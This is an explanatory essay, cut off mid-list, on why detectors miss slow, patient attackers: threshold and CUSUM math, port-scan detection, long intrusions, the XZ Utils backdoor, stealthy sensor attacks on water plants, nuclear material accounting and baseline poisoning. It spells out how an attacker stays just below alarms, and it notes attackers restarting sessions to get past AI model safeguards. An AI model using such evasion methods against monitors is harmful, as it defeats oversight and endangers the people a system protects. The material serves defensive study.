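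If an intruder opened a port at night and NSync ran in the morning, an accurate run would write the open port into the file. The log shows which account made the change and when, which could help an investigator. But NSync strips timestamps before the model reads the log, and the paper lists user account information as noise. Reducing the log to net effects also removes short-lived changes. If an intruder attached a new access rule to a server at midnight and detached it at four, the two entries would cancel out. The nightly comparison would also miss this change, even though the log had recorded it.

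Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Systems Foundation for Agentic Cloud Management*, criticise systems like NSync for acting only after the configuration files and the cloud have diverged. They are developing CloudWeaver, a layer between the cloud provider and the people or AI agents who issue commands. It keeps a map of the resources, with a history of who changed each one and why, and checks every request against the map before passing it on. A reviewer could use this history to question a port opened at night without a stated reason, but an intruder using a stolen account might supply a plausible reason.

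A clean check is weak evidence that an AI's edit fixed the problem. In *TerraProbe* (2026), 83.3% of AI-written repairs to Terraform files removed the security warning that prompted them, but Terraform could produce a working plan after only 39.6%. Some "deceptive fixes" passed both tests. The paper recommends rerunning every scanner after a repair, comparing Terraform's plans from before and after it, and reviewing whether sensitive rules still serve their purpose.

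### When the live reading is wrong

A comparison also fails if the file is right but the tool reading the live settings is wrong. Abuzakuk and colleagues describe a tool that looks up a server's address in a fixed list, then checks whether the server is reachable. If the network has since given that address to another device, the tool contacts the wrong machine, gets a reply and reports that the server is healthy. Running the tool again would give the same answer, just as the processor tests missed the same defect every time.

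Their system, RIVA, requires evidence from two different tools. A "verifier" agent works through the declared specification one property at a time. To test each property, a "tool generation" agent checks a shared record of earlier commands so that it can choose another method, then writes and runs new commands. For instance, it might read a program's logs first through the cluster's management software and then directly on the machine. The verifier can't reach a conclusion about a property until the record holds two results for it.

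The researchers tested RIVA on AIOpsLab, a benchmark from Microsoft Research that injects faults into a test system and asks an agent to detect, locate or explain them. In some runs they made one tool return an empty answer. Both RIVA and a single agent used gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from 2025. The table gives the average success rate of each.

| | All tools correct | Log tool returns nothing | Metrics tool returns nothing |
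|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 28% | 26% | 29% |
| RIVA, one result per property | 28% | 25% | 29% |
| RIVA, two results | 44% | 47% | 53% |
| RIVA, three results | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The paper summarises the runs with a faulty tool as an improvement from 27.3% to 50.0%. But the faulty tools barely affected the single agent's average, and RIVA did better with a broken tool than with working ones, so the figures are weak evidence of resistance to wrong answers. Abuzakuk and colleagues attribute most of the gain with working tools to the division of labour, which keeps failed commands out of the verifier's reasoning. An empty answer is also easier to distrust than a plausible wrong one, such as a reply from the wrong server.

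The last row has zeros because the benchmark rarely offers three different ways to test the same property. RIVA had no rule for accepting fewer, so it kept trying until it reached its step limit. When a command failed, the tool generation agent searched for a correction but didn't add the search to the shared record, so it often had to repeat the work for the next command.

These tasks involved finding faults, not comparing a declared file with live settings, so they measure drift detection only indirectly. The two-tool rule also depends on the tools failing independently. Two commands that take a server's address from the same outdated list will give the same wrong answer.

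## Intrusions paced to stay below each alarm

An intruder who logs in with a stolen password changes no settings, so comparing the live settings with a file finds nothing. Defenders often try to catch this kind of activity by counting events. A rule might allow ten failed logins per account per hour, or a certain number of connections per outside address per minute. Each rule has a unit (the account or the address) and a window (the hour or the minute). The rules don't add together events from different units or windows, which makes low-and-slow intrusions possible.

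The same arithmetic applies to refund fraud in shops. Suppose a chain of 50 shops handles about 500 refunds a day, and a manager investigates any payment card that receives more than three in one day. Fraudsters obtain 40 false refunds a day for 30 days, spread evenly over the shops. The table shows what the chain would count if they reused 20 cards and if they used a new card for each refund.

| Refunds counted per | 20 cards reused | New card each time | Without the fraud |
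|---|---|---|---|
| Card, per day | 2 | 1 | 0 or 1 |
| Card, per month | 60 | 1 | A few at most |
| Shop, per day | About 11 | About 11 | About 10 |
| Whole chain, per day | About 540 | About 540 | About 500 |

The daily rule misses the fraud in both cases. If the group reuses its cards, a longer window exposes the fraud, because no ordinary customer gets 60 refunds in a month. If every refund goes to a new card, counting by card fails over any window. The chain has to group its counts some other way, and in the table only the total for the whole chain shows much.

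The signal is weak even in the daily total. If refunds are independent, the total has a σ of about 22 (√500), so 40 extra refunds a day would raise it by 1.8σ. On average, a 3σ limit would take about nine days to detect that shift, and a CUSUM four or five. Refunds also rise at weekends and after Christmas, which increases σ and delays detection. If all 40 extra refunds happened in one shop, where σ is about 3, a single day's count would be enough to detect them.

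The chain could count refunds in every unit and over every time window, but each combination adds its own false alarms. It would also need to store each refund with its card, shop and date, because nobody can later regroup a log that records only passed checks.

### Scoring every connection

Computer networks have used rules like this for decades to detect port scans, in which somebody tries many addresses at a site to find machines that respond. One early system flagged any outside address that contacted more than 15 machines within a set time window. As Jung, Paxson and colleagues (2004) point out in *Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing*, anyone who knows the window can evade such a rule by scanning more slowly. Such rules can also flag innocent programs, such as the crawlers search engines use to index websites.

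Their own method, the threshold random walk, has no window. It relies on a scanner failing to connect much more often than an ordinary visitor, because the scanner doesn't know which addresses are in use. They assume that 80% of an ordinary visitor's attempts succeed, compared with 20% of a scanner's.

The detector keeps a score for each outside address, starting at 1, and updates it whenever that address tries a machine it hasn't tried before. A scanner's attempt fails with probability 0.8 and an ordinary visitor's with probability 0.2, so a failure multiplies the score by 4 and a success divides it by 4. The score is therefore the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the whole sequence of results would be from a scanner than from an ordinary visitor.

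The limits depend on the error rates the operator will accept. To catch 99% of scanners while flagging no more than about 1% of ordinary visitors, the detector declares a visitor a scanner when the score reaches 0.99/0.01, or 99, and harmless when it falls to 0.01/0.99, or 1/99. Four failed attempts in a row raise the score to 4, 16, 64 and then 256, which triggers the alarm. If only the third attempt succeeds, the score goes 4, 16, 4, 16, 64, 256, and the alarm comes on the sixth attempt.

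The calculation doesn't include the time between attempts, so four failures a minute apart give the same score as four failures a day apart. The method belongs to the same family as CUSUM and the test that researchers applied to Harold Shipman's patients.

Jung and colleagues tested it on 24 hours of connection records from each of two research laboratories and compared it with two widely used detectors, Bro and Snort. As configured at the laboratories, Bro raised an alarm when an outside address had tried 20 different machines, counting only failed attempts for common services such as the web. Snort raised an alarm when an address tried five machines within 60 seconds. These are the results from the larger site, Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory.

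| | Threshold random walk | Bro | Snort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known scanners flagged (of 121) | 121 | 121 | 63 |
| Suspected scanners flagged (of 692) | 659 | 0 | 28 |
| Apparently harmless visitors flagged (of 2,811) | 30 | 0 | 57 |
| Average number of machines tried before the alarm | 4.1 | 21.4 | 14.1 |

Part of this advantage comes from how the researchers defined a scanner. The 121 known scanners were the ones Bro had already flagged, so Bro was bound to find them all. The suspected scanners were visitors with a failure rate above 80%, and the new method also measures failures. The researchers admit that this argument is "nearly circular", though they found that the suspects resembled known attackers in other ways. Most of the false alarms involved web crawlers and proxies, which pass on traffic for many users.

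The table also leaves out addresses that tried fewer than four machines, because the method needs at least four results to reach a verdict. At Berkeley, 54,921 outside addresses looked like scanners, but only 692 of them had tried four or more machines that day. Some of the other 54,000 or so may have been working together, but the detector can't identify such groups because it keeps a separate score for each address. Jung and colleagues say that they don't aim to detect scans divided among many sources, and that adapting the method to do so looks difficult. They mention an earlier system, SPICE, that collected unusual packets over days or weeks and looked for groups among them, but it needed much more computing.

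The detector also has to keep a score for every visitor, so an attacker who floods it with connections from forged addresses can fill up the memory for these scores and then scan unnoticed. The method could also flag too many scanners to block. It found nearly 14,000 in one day at Berkeley once the researchers included worms and similar attacks. The laboratory normally blocked the scanners that Bro found, but its blocking system couldn't handle thousands of new blocks a day.

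Alsaleh and van Oorschot note in *Revisiting Network Scanning Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* that machines and services now often come and go. An ordinary visitor may therefore fail to connect because a machine is no longer there, so a failed connection is weaker evidence of a scan.

A more basic weakness is that every successful connection lowers a visitor's score. In the researchers' simulation, the detector also stopped monitoring any address it had classed as harmless. They acknowledge that successful connections to known servers could therefore hide a scan. CUSUM limits this problem because its total can't fall below zero.

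### Intrusions longer than the logs

Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates break-ins, found a median dwell time of 14 days in its 2025 investigations, up from 11 the year before (Kutscher, 2026, *M-Trends 2026*). The median was 122 days for intrusions involving espionage or North Korean IT workers, who get remote jobs at foreign companies under false identities.

The overall median dwell time is a poor guide to how quickly defenders notice intrusions, because it covers only those that somebody eventually found, and some of those ended when the attackers chose to reveal themselves. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) found that the attackers told the victim in 14% of all cases and in 44% of ransomware cases, where criminals typically lock a company's files and demand payment. Organisations discovered the intrusion themselves 52% of the time, up from 43% in 2024.

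The longest intrusions in the report lasted 393 days on average and involved BRICKSTORM, a backdoor (a hidden way back into a system) that intruders install on equipment such as routers. Routers can't run the security software that companies put on laptops and servers, and they have little storage for logs. Kutscher notes that the backdoor also routinely survives a reboot.

Many organisations delete their logs after 90 days. If such an organisation discovers an intruder on day 393, its logs go back only to day 303, and the record of how the intruder got in has been gone for ten months. The median espionage case lasted 122 days, so more than half of those cases would also have outlasted a 90-day log. Investigators can see the intruder's recent activity, but they may not know which weakness to fix or what the intruder took in the first months. Mandiant warns that a company in this position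 may have to assume the worst and tell its customers so.

A running total could still raise an alarm after somebody had deleted the old records, but it wouldn't show how the intruder got in.

A short history can also make the intruder look normal. Suppose a program learns each account's usual behaviour from the last 90 days and raises an alarm when something departs from it. By the 91st day of a steady intrusion, the intruder has been active on every day in the baseline, so the program is more likely to catch the intruder in the first week than in the second year.

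Keeping logs for 400 days takes more than four times as much storage as keeping them for 90. Mandiant recommends keeping them well beyond 90 days, in a central place away from the machines that produce them, because skilled intruders wipe the logs on machines they control. It also recommends an alarm for when a machine unexpectedly stops sending logs. That alarm needs almost no history, and it works against an intruder who stops the logging to avoid leaving evidence.

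### Hand-offs in 22 seconds

The same investigations also give defenders a strong reason to act quickly. Criminals often divide the work, so that one group breaks in and another uses the access, for example to install ransomware. The median time between the break-in and the hand-off to the second group fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. The first group used to sell access on underground markets, but now it often installs the second group's tools during the break-in.

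An hourly check would come half an hour after the break-in on average, about 80 times too late to prevent the hand-off, and a month of history wouldn't help. Responding to the first alert would help, even if it looks minor, such as a routine malware warning on a single laptop. Mandiant advises treating such alerts as urgent, which means more work on false alarms.

The 22 seconds is the time the second group takes to get access, and the damage may come later. Mandiant describes the second group as using its access on its own timeline, so a defender who reacts within minutes may still be in time, but one who has tuned everything to find slow trends probably won't be. A company can't know in advance whether it will face espionage, which calls for long records, or ransomware, which calls for immediate action.

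### XZ Utils

Long records help only if they contain something suspicious. Several years of public records for XZ Utils, a free data-compression program included in most Linux systems, contained very little that was suspicious.

One volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the program for most of its history. The project's public mailing list and code history show that somebody using the name Jia Tan sent a first patch in October 2021 and then made useful contributions. In 2022, several other accounts complained on the mailing list that Collin was too slow and pressed for a new maintainer. Many people now suspect that whoever controlled Jia Tan also controlled those accounts. By March 2023, Jia Tan was publishing official releases.

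In February 2024 Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 of XZ Utils, which contained a backdoor. On some Linux systems, sshd, the program that handles remote logins, loads part of XZ Utils. The backdoor would have let whoever held a secret key run commands on those systems. It got into test versions of Debian and Fedora, two widely used kinds of Linux, but not into their stable versions.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer who works on the database PostgreSQL, found the backdoor in XZ Utils by accident. While measuring the speed of some software, he noticed that failed logins to his test machine were using a surprising amount of processor time. He also remembered an odd error from an automated test of PostgreSQL a few weeks earlier, after a software update. He traced both to XZ Utils, and on 29 March 2024 he reported to a security mailing list that a login attempt took 0.807 seconds with the new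 version and 0.299 seconds without it.

A check for trends in Jia Tan's contributions probably would not have caught the attack sooner. Most of the patches seem to have been ordinary, so a running total of faults would have stayed low for more than two years. This good record also made matters worse, because the project relied on it when it gave Jia Tan more responsibility. The scan detector has the same weakness, since it counts each success as evidence of good intentions. A project that gave no credit for past work would be safer in this respect, but it could never replace a tired volunteer.

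Comparing the project with its state in 2021 would have shown that a new person could publish releases. That was important, but the same check would raise an alarm at every project that changes hands, and projects nearly always change hands for good reasons. A few of Jia Tan's changes look worse in hindsight. In July 2023, for instance, Jia Tan got a feature of the program switched off in a free Google service that tests software for faults, and the backdoor later used that feature. The explanation given at the time was plausible, as were the reasons for the five changes to the access rule.

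The login time is a better candidate. The change was sudden, so detecting it hardly required tracking a trend. If login times on a quiet machine vary with a σ of 0.05 seconds, an extra half second is a shift of 10σ, and a single threshold would catch it on the first login. Over a busy network, where σ might be half a second, the shift is only 1σ, and a CUSUM would work better. Either way, someone would have had to be recording login times since before the update, and someone would have had to investigate the delay instead of treating it as an ordinary side effect of new software.

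A check without any history might also have caught the backdoor. Part of it was in the packaged release but not in the public code that people review, so comparing the two would have revealed a difference. But packaged releases routinely contained extra files generated by software tools, so a reviewer would have had to find one altered file among many harmless ones.

By the usual definition, the dwell time was about five weeks, from the release of version 5.6.0 to Freund's message. It doesn't include the 28 months of preparation, when there was no compromise to detect. Freund did use memory, though, when he connected the slow logins with the earlier test error, either of which might have looked like a small nuisance alone. No system had stored the two together, so someone had to have seen both to connect them.

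### AI and the cost of patience

Somebody put a great deal of work into two years of friendly contributions to a volunteer project, and one worry about AI is that it makes such persistence easier. On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* that AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September. Three weeks earlier, Martin (2026) had written in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that AI was uncovering many more software weaknesses but that experts had not yet seen a matching rise in their use.

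The attackers combined software built for testing a company's defences with cheap open AI models or illegally resold access to other models. Johnson (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the officials named speed, persistence and low cost as the changes. None of the weaknesses were new, and ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly all of the attacks.

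The AI-driven attacks that the NCSC describes try everything a target has on the internet in quick succession, which generates so much traffic that they are easy to detect. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency's caution that this "may not always be the case if future frameworks prioritise stealth". A program could in principle wait weeks between attempts with almost no effort from the attacker, so labour would limit patient attacks less than it used to. That is still a prediction, and the reported incidents don't show it happening.

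Some safeguards against attackers also have no memory of earlier attempts. Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike told a conference in November that attackers easily overcome the safeguards of older open models, and that when other methods fail they can start a new session and try again.

A long-running attack can also be noisy. *The “City-Forum” Campaign* (Bachrach, 2026) describes a single server that was collecting records from customer-service websites that companies run on Salesforce and ServiceNow. Its internet address had been in use since at least March 2025 and was still active 17 months later, in August 2026. Nobody knows when the collecting began, so the campaign may be much shorter. The busiest target logged more than 560,000 events from that address. At another, requests rose from tens a day to hundreds.

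SecurityWeek's *Stealthy ‘City-Forum’ Attacks Target Salesforce and ServiceNow With Custom Toolset* says the attacks were hard to detect because the requests were legitimate in form. The sites' owners had left the records open to anonymous visitors, usually by mistake, so the sites were set up to answer each request. The attacker hadn't spread the requests over many addresses, so a simple count per address over a week would have made the server sending them stand out. Only companies that kept detailed logs and checked them could have found the evidence.

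Looking for these intrusions takes people, who are in short supply. Kobie (2026) reported in *Security companies are turning away would-be clients* on 1 December that some security firms lack the capacity to deal with the rise in attacks, though not everyone in the industry agrees.

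## What an undetected adversary can still do

Suppose an attacker knows a detector's method and threshold, and always stays just below the alarm. The detection rate, the share of attacks caught, is the usual measure of a detector, but against this attacker it is always zero. Lowering the threshold doesn't raise the rate, because the attacker adjusts, but it forces the attacker to act more gently. *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems* (Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposed judging a detector by how much damage an undetected attacker can do in a given time, for a given average time between false alarms.

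They studied the computers that run pumps, valves and other physical equipment. These systems can predict their next sensor reading from physical laws. If a pump is filling a tank, for example, the level should rise by a known amount each minute. The detector measures the gap between the predicted and actual readings. A memoryless test compares each gap with a threshold τ, while CUSUM adds up the gaps after subtracting an allowance δ from each.

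An attacker who controls the sensor can choose what it reports. Against the memoryless test, the worst undetected attack has a gap of τ at every reading. Against CUSUM, the attacker can begin with one large gap that takes the total up to its limit. After that, the attacker can sustain a gap of only δ, because anything larger would push the total over.

### Overfilling a tank

Suppose a tank overflows if its real level gets 300 mm above the reported one. The sensor reports once a minute, and the detectors predict each level from the previous reading. The gap between the predicted and reported levels normally has a standard deviation of 1 mm. A false reading also makes the next prediction wrong, so the errors add up. The table gives the fastest undetected attack on three detectors, each of which raises a false alarm about every six to eight hours.

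| Detector | Hidden error after n readings | Time to overflow |
|---|---|---|
| Single threshold at 3σ | 3n mm | 1 hour 40 minutes |
| CUSUM, δ = 0.5σ, limit 5σ | 5 + 0.5n mm | 9 hours 50 minutes |
| CUSUM, δ = 0.25σ, limit 8σ | 8 + 0.25n mm | 19 hours 28 minutes |

CUSUM doesn't prevent the overflow, but it gives someone many more hours to notice the problem at the tank. It does worse than the single threshold only on the first reading, where it allows an error of 5.5 mm instead of 3 mm.

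The difference grows if the operator wants fewer false alarms. For a site that checks 1,000 quantities, the limits calculated earlier were 4.15σ for a single threshold and about 9.1σ for CUSUM. With these limits, the attacker would make this tank overflow after 73 readings instead of 100 under the single threshold, and after 582 instead of 590 under CUSUM. The single threshold loses more because raising it allows a larger deviation at every reading, whereas raising the CUSUM limit allows extra deviation only once.

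The version of CUSUM that Urbina and colleagues use has a smaller advantage, because it adds up the size of each gap regardless of direction. The allowance must therefore exceed the average size of an ordinary gap, about 0.8σ, or the total would keep climbing on a healthy system. This slows the attacker by a factor of less than four compared with a threshold of 3σ.

To use the initial jump safely, the attacker must know the running total. Murguia and Ruths (2017), in *Characterization of Model-Based Detectors for CPS Sensor Faults/Attacks*, call this an inherent security advantage of CUSUM, since the total is never sent over the network and an outsider would need the whole history of readings to work it out. (CPS stands for cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment.) But the secrecy protects only against the jump, because a gap of exactly δ leaves the total unchanged,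 whatever its value. An attacker who doesn't know the total can skip the jump and still cause the overflow about ten minutes later.

### Experiments on a water plant

Urbina and colleagues tested these ideas on a room-sized water treatment plant built for research. The controller closes one tank's inlet when the sensor reports 0.8 m, and the tank overflows at 1.1 m. Their attack made the reported level rise more slowly than the real one, and a hidden error of 0.3 m was enough to cause a spill.

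The researchers ran 20 undetected attacks of about 40 minutes each. With the memoryless test, the attacks could spill a large amount of water unless the threshold was set very low, which caused many false alarms. With CUSUM, a threshold that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes on average prevented the spill, and the researchers considered this rate tolerable. It still means eight or nine false alarms a day from one tank, which would be hard to accept in a plant with hundreds of sensors. The estimate is also rough because it comes from eight hours of normal operation, and so from only about three false alarms.

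The acidity experiment went less well for the defender. The controller keeps the water's pH near 7 by switching an acid pump on and off, and water below pH 5 damages the filters and pipes. The researchers tried simple attacks first. CUSUM caught all of them, so a plant that stopped testing there would have recorded a 100% detection rate. The memoryless test missed one attack, in which the pump kept running after the controller had sent the command to stop.

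The researchers then tested an attacker who knew the detector, using CUSUM in every run and changing only the model that predicted the pH. The attacker could get the pH below 5 in less than three minutes with a linear model, and in a little more than five with the most detailed nonlinear model. The attacker could eventually do this with every model, so memory and better prediction only delayed the drop. The settings in this comparison also gave a false alarm roughly every 30 seconds to two minutes, which few operators would accept.

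Other defences, such as comparing related signals, can help where a longer memory can't. Urbina and colleagues recorded traffic at a large working water facility in the United States and found thousands of pairs of signals that rose and fell together. Predicting one signal from its partner as well as from its own past reduced what an attacker who controlled only one of the two could do undetected.

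A controller can also have memory. In a simulated power grid where the attacker controlled the equipment instead of the sensors, a controller that responded only to the current error in the grid's frequency let the attacker hold the frequency away from 60 Hz. One that also responded to the accumulated error brought it back to 60 Hz, though the temporary deviation could still be large, and a sudden change of more than 0.5 Hz can damage generators. Using the accumulated error doesn't work against false sensor readings, because the controller then corrects the wrong number.

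### Where the remaining room comes from

Murguia and Ruths calculated how much CUSUM reduces the worst lasting damage, compared with a memoryless test, when several sensors feed one detector. Their detector squares each sensor's gap, in units of σ, and adds the squares into one score (with a correction if the sensors' errors are related). On a healthy system the score averages m, the number of sensors. The memoryless test raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold α, and CUSUM subtracts an allowance b, slightly above m, from each score. Because damage scales with the gap while the score scales with its square, the worst lasting damage under the memoryless test is √(α/b) times the worst under CUSUM.

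With two sensors and false alarms on 1% of readings, α is 9.21 and b is about 2, so the ratio is 2.1. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, α is 4.60 and the ratio is 1.5. (By the paper's own formula, the memoryless test is at least two times worse only near 1%, not over this whole range as the paper states.) For 50 sensors and 1% false alarms, α is about 76 and the ratio is only 1.2. A detector that pools many sensors in one score therefore loses most of the benefit of memory. Running a separate CUSUM on each sensor avoids this, but there are more limits to set and more chances of a false alarm.

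A longer memory doesn't reduce the damage to zero either. *Tuning Windowed Chi-Squared Detectors for Sensor Attacks* (2017) analyses detectors that add up the squared score over a window of recent readings. As the window gets longer, the damage an undetected attacker can do falls towards a fixed minimum, because squaring removes the direction of each gap. Ordinary scatter in one sensor has an average square of σ², and so does a constant gap of 1σ in one direction. An attacker who replaces the scatter with that constant gap gets the same average score as a healthy sensor.

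*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) closes this loophole by adding a test of whether the gaps look random, so the attacker can no longer always push in the same direction. The best remaining attack uses the largest gap it can as often as it can, and balances it with very small gaps in the other direction.

False alarms also affect what the attacker can do, because an operator who is used to one every six hours may notice if they stop. *On Reachable Sets of Hidden CPS Sensor Attacks* (2017) therefore considers attackers who keep the alarm rate unchanged, and measures the damage by the range of states they can push the system into. *Distributionally Robust Tuning of Anomaly Detectors in Cyber-Physical Systems with Stealthy Attacks* (2019) finds that this kind of range grows steeply as the operator demands fewer false alarms. It also warns that a threshold based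 on the bell curve can give far more false alarms than planned when the real scatter has another shape.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

More recent work mostly agrees that memory helps, but also shows how much depends on the attacker's knowledge. Albustami and Taha (2025), in *Breaking the Flow and the Bank*, simulated attacks on city water networks. A memoryless test that pooled its sensors let through larger false readings than a CUSUM on each sensor. In one simulation with CUSUM in place, five hours of false readings within 5% of the true values raised that day's pumping cost by about 63% by making a pump run inefficiently. The simulation let pumps run at speeds that real utilities would normally rule out, so the increase might be smaller in a real network.

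In the same simulations, a simple physical check that needs no memory could expose some attacks. Water that flows into a junction has to flow out or reach a customer. Attacks that didn't account for this created discrepancies of up to 400 gallons a minute, which an operator could spot at once.

Kreso, Tarif and colleagues (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems*, tested detection methods on recorded attacks from the testbed that Urbina and colleagues had used. A method that looked at the sensors one moment at a time flagged 53% of what it should have, a measure called recall. Their own method, which compares the last 60 readings with normal behaviour, had a recall of 77%. In one slow attack on a water level, it raised the alarm after 43.5 seconds, while a neural network that also used earlier readings took 88 seconds.

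Not all of this gain comes from memory, since the methods differ in other ways. The recorded attackers also didn't adapt to the detector, so the results are weak evidence of how it would perform against one who did. In *No Need to Know Physics* (2020), Erba and Tippenhauer found that even an attacker with no model of the plant could easily deceive three of four published detectors with false sensor data. In some cases, a sensor reporting a constant value cut recall to zero.

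CUSUM also depends on the attack leaving some trace in the readings. In *Design and Detection of Covert Man-in-the-Middle Cyberattacks on Water Treatment Plants*, Mattos, Schmidt and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker who corrects the sensor data to hide the attack's effects. They found CUSUM slower and less reliable than a detector that had learned the normal pattern of readings over time. The trace comes from errors in the attacker's model of the plant, so a perfect model would leave none for either detector to find. Urbina and colleagues similarly found that an attacker who controls every sensor and every piece of equipment can report exactly the predicted values while doing anything to the plant.

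None of the 30 public incidents at water facilities that Mattos and colleagues reviewed led to contamination, largely because operators could switch to manual control.

### Missing plutonium

Nuclear inspectors have long had to consider an opponent who knows how they check. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept inspections meant to prevent the diversion of nuclear material to weapons, according to the safeguards glossary of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA, 2022). The state under inspection may itself be diverting material, and it knows its own plant better than any inspector.

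Plants that handle plutonium as liquid or powder can't count it like coins, so they measure it. Over each accounting period, the material unaccounted for, or MUF, is

MUF = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

The MUF is almost never zero, even if nobody has taken anything, because measurements have errors and some material sticks to pipes and vessels. Inspectors distinguish abrupt diversion, in which a large amount disappears at once, from protracted diversion, in which small amounts disappear over a long period. The cumulative MUF, which is the sum of the MUF over successive periods, is better at revealing protracted diversion.

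The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a weapon. Suppose a plant closes its accounts every month, and the errors in each month's MUF are independent with a σ of 2 kg. If an inspector accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm over a year, the limit is 5.3 kg for a single month and 11.4 kg for the year's total. The table gives the chance that each test detects the loss of 8 kg.

| Test | 8 kg in one month | 8 kg spread over 12 months |
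|---|---|---|
| Each month's MUF | 92% | 12% |
| The year's cumulative MUF | 31% | 31% |
| Both, each with a 2.5% chance of a false alarm | At least 87% | At least 21% |

A diverter who knows that the inspector uses only the monthly test would spread the theft over the year. The annual test removes that advantage, but it is much worse at detecting a sudden theft, and the alarm for a January theft comes in December. Using both tests is a reasonable compromise, though it still misses most slow thefts.

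Page's test, which is CUSUM applied to the MUF, falls between the two. It can raise an alarm in any month and doesn't need a fixed year, but its allowance makes it better at detecting some patterns of theft than others. With an allowance of half a σ, or 1 kg a month, a steady theft of 0.67 kg a month would usually leave the running total near zero. A smaller allowance would catch that theft more often, but keeping false alarms equally rare would require a higher alarm limit, and the test would be slower to detect larger thefts.

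Statisticians have disagreed about how to choose a test for diversion of nuclear material. Speed and Culpin (1986), in *The Role of Statistics in Nuclear-Materials Accounting*, criticised the existing criteria and procedures and proposed alternatives. The choice is difficult partly because an inspector must first decide which thefts matter most, and statistics can't settle that. By 1990, when Annibal wrote a thesis on accounting at the Dounreay reprocessing plant in Scotland, the candidates included the material unaccounted for (MUF), the cumulative MUF, Page's test, and filters that try to separate losses from measurement errors.

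More frequent accounting can detect a theft sooner. Smith, Stirpe and Shipley, writing about Los Alamos's work on "dynamic" accounting, argue that plants handling large quantities of material need new methods of control. But closing the accounts more often doesn't improve the instruments, and it makes successive results depend on each other, since one period's closing stock is the next period's opening stock. If the January measurement of closing stock is 1 kg too high, January's MUF is 1 kg too low and February's is 1 kg too high. This error cancels out in the cumulative MUF, but a test that treats the months as independent will have the wrong false-alarm rate.

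Errors that repeat every month do not cancel. If a plant processes 600 kg of plutonium a month and the scale for outgoing material reads 0.1% too low, the accounts show a loss of 0.6 kg every month, or 7.2 kg a year. This looks almost exactly like the protracted theft, however long the record. To tell them apart, an inspector would have to recalibrate the scale or measure the material another way.

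An alarm also does little good if nobody acts on it. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Can nuclear fuel production in Iran and elsewhere be safeguarded against diversion*, accounting discrepancies at plutonium plants in Japan and Europe have remained unresolved for years or decades because the IAEA has been reluctant to treat them as violations. A diverter who expects this reluctance has less reason to stay below the alarm threshold.

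### Baselines that learn from the attacker

All of these calculations assume that the attacker can't change the baseline, but a detector that learns what is normal from recent data also learns from the attacker's activity. *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009) studied this problem in a detector for large computer networks. The detector learns the main traffic patterns across all the network's links and flags traffic that doesn't fit them. An attacker who adds junk traffic to a link during the learning period can make large swings on that link part of the normal pattern. A later attempt to overwhelm a target with traffic over the same link may then raise no alarm.

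Suppose a server sends an average of 10 GB of data a day, with a standard deviation (σ) of 1 GB, and a simpler detector compares each day's traffic with the average of the previous 30 days. If traffic grows by v GB a day, that average lags by 15.5 days, so today's traffic exceeds it by 15.5v. An intruder who can top up each day's ordinary traffic to a chosen total stays below a 3σ threshold as long as 15.5v is less than 3 GB, which allows growth of 0.19 GB a day. The table gives the extra traffic an intruder could reach after a year of steady growth without triggering an alarm.

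| Baseline | Single threshold at 3σ | CUSUM with an allowance of 0.5σ |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the last 30 days | 71 GB a day | 12 GB a day |
| Average of the last 365 days | 6 GB a day | 1 GB a day |
| Fixed at 10 GB | 3 GB a day | 0.5 GB a day |

With a 30-day baseline, even CUSUM lets the intruder more than double the server's traffic. With either moving baseline, the extra traffic could keep growing in the second year, whereas the fixed baseline limits it permanently. In this example, the choice of baseline matters more than whether the detector uses CUSUM.

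As a defence, Rubinstein and colleagues kept the detector learning but replaced its standard method of finding the main patterns with a more robust one, on which a minority of extreme values has less influence. Poisoned data then did much less harm. Having the detector learn more patterns did not help.

A robust method, such as using the median (the middle value) instead of the average, protects a detector against bursts of false data, but not against a patient intruder who changes all the data. In the server example, suppose the intruder sends an extra 50 GB on three of the 30 days, and the detector learns from those days despite any alarms. The average rises by 5 GB, but the median rises by only about 0.14 GB. If traffic instead rises by the same amount every day, the median is no better than the average, because both are 15.5 days out of date.

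A fixed baseline avoids this, but it goes out of date when normal behaviour really changes. Erba and Tippenhauer note that sensors themselves drift, which can cause false alarms if the detector relies on old statistics. If the server's legitimate traffic grows by 20% a year, it will be 2σ above the fixed baseline after 12 months. The 3σ threshold will then raise a false alarm about every six days, and a CUSUM with a limit of 5σ will raise one about every four days.

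The operator could use both baselines. The 30-day average would catch sudden changes, and a second alarm would go off whenever that average moved more than 2 GB from the fixed value. Legitimate growth of 20% a year would set off the second alarm about once a year, and somebody would have to find out where the extra traffic came from before resetting the fixed value. If an intruder's traffic also grew at that rate, the alarm would go off after about six months. But if the investigator attributed all the growth to new customers, the intruder's share would become part of the new baseline.

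## When the periodic checker is an AI agent

AI agents now sometimes read the previous night's logs or find out where a server's extra traffic came from. An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it run commands, read files and send messages. It can run on a timer, and each time it starts, does one bounded task, reports and stops.

Anthropic documents how this works in Claude Code, its coding agent. Suppose a small online shop wants an agent to check its systems every morning at 6:07. As of November 2026, a run goes roughly like this.

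1. The timer starts a new session on Anthropic's machines. The session receives a prompt that the owner saved in advance, such as "Check that last night's backup finished by 6:00, read the error log, and post a report in the team's chat."
2. The software makes a fresh copy of the shop's repository, the store that holds its program files.
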